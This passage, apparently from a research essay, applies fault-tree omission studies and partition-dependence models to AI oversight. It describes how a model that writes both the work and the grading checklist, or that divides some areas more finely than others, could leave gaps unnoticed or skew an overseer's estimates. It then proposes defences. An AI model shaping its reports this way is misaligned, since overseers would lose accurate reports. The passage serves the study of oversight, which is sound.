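|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 26.4% | 43.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.5% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |

The answers were nearly the same as those of people who had forgotten the missing branches. On a scale from 0% (complete forgetting) to 100% (full allowance for the missing branches), the share given to "all other problems" scored 4%. A second group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, scored 14%.

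Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience also underestimated "all other problems", giving it 21.5% where 44.1% would have been right, which is 34% on the same scale. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students, but these figures suggest that knowledge helped, though the comparison involved only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports this reading, since people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned list but still didn't adjust fully.

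In a follow-up study, people who saw a fault tree with branches removed also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. An incomplete list of risks can therefore make the whole look safer.

### Support theory and the pull towards equal shares

In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which explains why an item receives less weight when it has no heading of its own. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

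P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Dividing a description into parts usually raises its total support, because the parts make people think of possibilities that the general description does not. Suppose a reviewer asks what is most likely to be wrong with a report. "Factual errors" and "anything else" each have a support of 4, so the share for factual errors is 50%. If the reviewer divides "anything else" into missing topics (3), weak arguments (2) and other problems (2), its support rises to 7 and the share for factual errors falls to 36%. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same effect in fault trees, where people judged a branch to be more important when it was shown as two branches.

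Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, describe a related bias called partition dependence. They suggest that people begin by giving each of the n listed possibilities an equal share, 1/n, and then adjust too little for what they know. A model that Clemen and Ulu (2008) discuss in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* combines the two influences as a weighted sum. In simplified form, the judged share of item i is

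w × eᵢ + (1 − w) × 1/n

where eᵢ is the share that the evidence supports and w is the weight a person gives to the evidence.

If w = 0.6 and 10% of a conference's problems concern access for disabled visitors, the judged share for access is 0.06 + 0.10, or 16%, when it is one of four headings on a list. When it is one of 20, the share is 0.06 + 0.02, or 8%. Splitting a subject into several headings raises its judged share. If the venue causes 20% of the problems, it gets 22% as one of four headings, but 32% in total if it fills three headings out of six. A model that habitually divides one area more finely than others could therefore make an overseer overestimate that area's importance.

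The pull towards equal shares cannot by itself explain the fault-tree results. The pruned trees had four branches, so the pull could lower "all other problems" from its correct share of 46.8% to no less than 25%. The students gave it 14.0%, and even the mechanics gave it less than 25%. Most of the missing causes apparently didn't come to mind, so they contributed little support.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four earlier experiments on partition dependence with 603 Americans. Some questions compared one possibility with everything else, such as whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week. Others asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday, which brings seven possibilities to mind. In most of the scenarios, the wording shifted people's estimates as the theory predicts, but less than in the original experiments.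 The shift also appeared when people had some relevant evidence, such as part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate. However, the effect was not consistent in an experiment where people chose whether to take a bet. An overseer has to estimate how likely work is to contain faults and then accept or reject it, so the bias could matter less for the decision than for the estimate.

### When the same model writes the work and the list

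A model that omits access for disabled visitors from a conference plan may also omit it from its report on the plan and from the checklist for grading the report. The report then passes every item on the checklist. Splitting the report into claims doesn't reveal the omission, because a missing topic produces no claims to check.

The list also makes the overseer less likely to look for problems outside it. Going by the fault-tree figures, an overseer who divides ten hours according to where faults seem likely would spend 1.4 hours on problems outside the list, when the missing branches would justify 4.7. If the model regularly leaves out the same part, the work therefore has a gap that people are less likely to find. Model plans do leave out steps that people include, and such gaps can add up over several levels of division.

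These results are about people, but language models now do much of the grading. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether pruned lists or equal shares bias model judges in the same way. A model judge might do better than the students because it can compare a long report with a long list of requirements without tiring. It might do worse if it is similar to the model that wrote the list, because it may overlook the same requirements.

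The fault-tree experiment would be easy to adapt to model judges. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of reports, give the judges either a full checklist or a pruned one, and ask what share of the faults falls under "other". Scoring the answers on the same scale, from forgetting the missing items to fully allowing for them, would allow direct comparison with the students' 4% and the mechanics' 34%. Researchers should also count how many planted faults the judges find when no item covers them, since a judge could estimate the shares badly and still notice the faults. Comparing checklists from the judge's own model with checklists from a different one would show whether a shared blind spot makes the judge perform worse.

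### What an overseer can do

An overseer can write a list before seeing the model's, so that the model's headings don't shape it and omissions show up as differences between the two lists. This takes a long time when the subject is complicated. The legal checklist took ten hours, though it then served for 100 cases, or about six minutes each. A shorter list of top-level headings would take less time and still cover the division where an omission does the most damage. The experiments Slovic and colleagues describe support this remedy only indirectly, because all the participants received a finished tree. The mechanics' results suggest that even an expert's list will have gaps.

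Asking several models to divide the task takes less human time, but each extra model adds to the cost and lengthens the combined list. As with repeated samples from one model, the combined list includes a necessary item only if at least one of the divisions does. If three models each miss 30% of the necessary items independently, the combined list misses under 3%, but if all three miss the same 20%, it misses at least 20%. The similar category trees in *TaxoBench* are a reason to expect some shared omissions. Changing the instructions may also help, since VeriScore and FActScore made different kinds of errors even when the same model did the splitting.

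A separate search for missing parts takes only one or two more calls to a model. In a similar test, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o check a list of claims for errors, including omissions, and used its comments to revise the list. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, balanced accuracy with FActScore rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT answers and from 49.9% to 56.7% on the longer Bing Chat answers. With VeriScore, the method more prone to omissions, it rose by only about one point on each. The review therefore seems to have been better at fixing excessive splitting than at restoring missing claims.

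Finding omissions was also easier in that test than it would be in a plan, because GPT-4o could compare the claims with the original text. A general reminder that something may be missing is unlikely to be enough, since the warning that the fault tree was probably incomplete had little effect. Specific questions, such as who might be unable to use the venue, should work better, but somebody has to think of them.

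Checking the whole as well as the parts can catch errors in how the parts connect, such as the lost connection between the Su-57's success and its performance in combat. For short texts, this requires only one more check, and the results for MiniCheck suggest that a strong verifier may judge a short text better as a whole than in parts. For long reports, checking the whole can be superficial, as the bunched scores from the general rubric in the modelling contest suggest.

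Using both checks also rejects more good work. Suppose each catches 70% of bad reports and rejects 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent and the overseer rejects any report that fails either check, the two together catch 91% of bad reports but reject 19% of good ones. The overseer could reject fewer good reports by reading a report closely when the checks disagree, instead of rejecting it. But close reading takes time, and *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* leaves open whether verdicts on single claims help human fact-checkers find missing evidence or only give them more to read.
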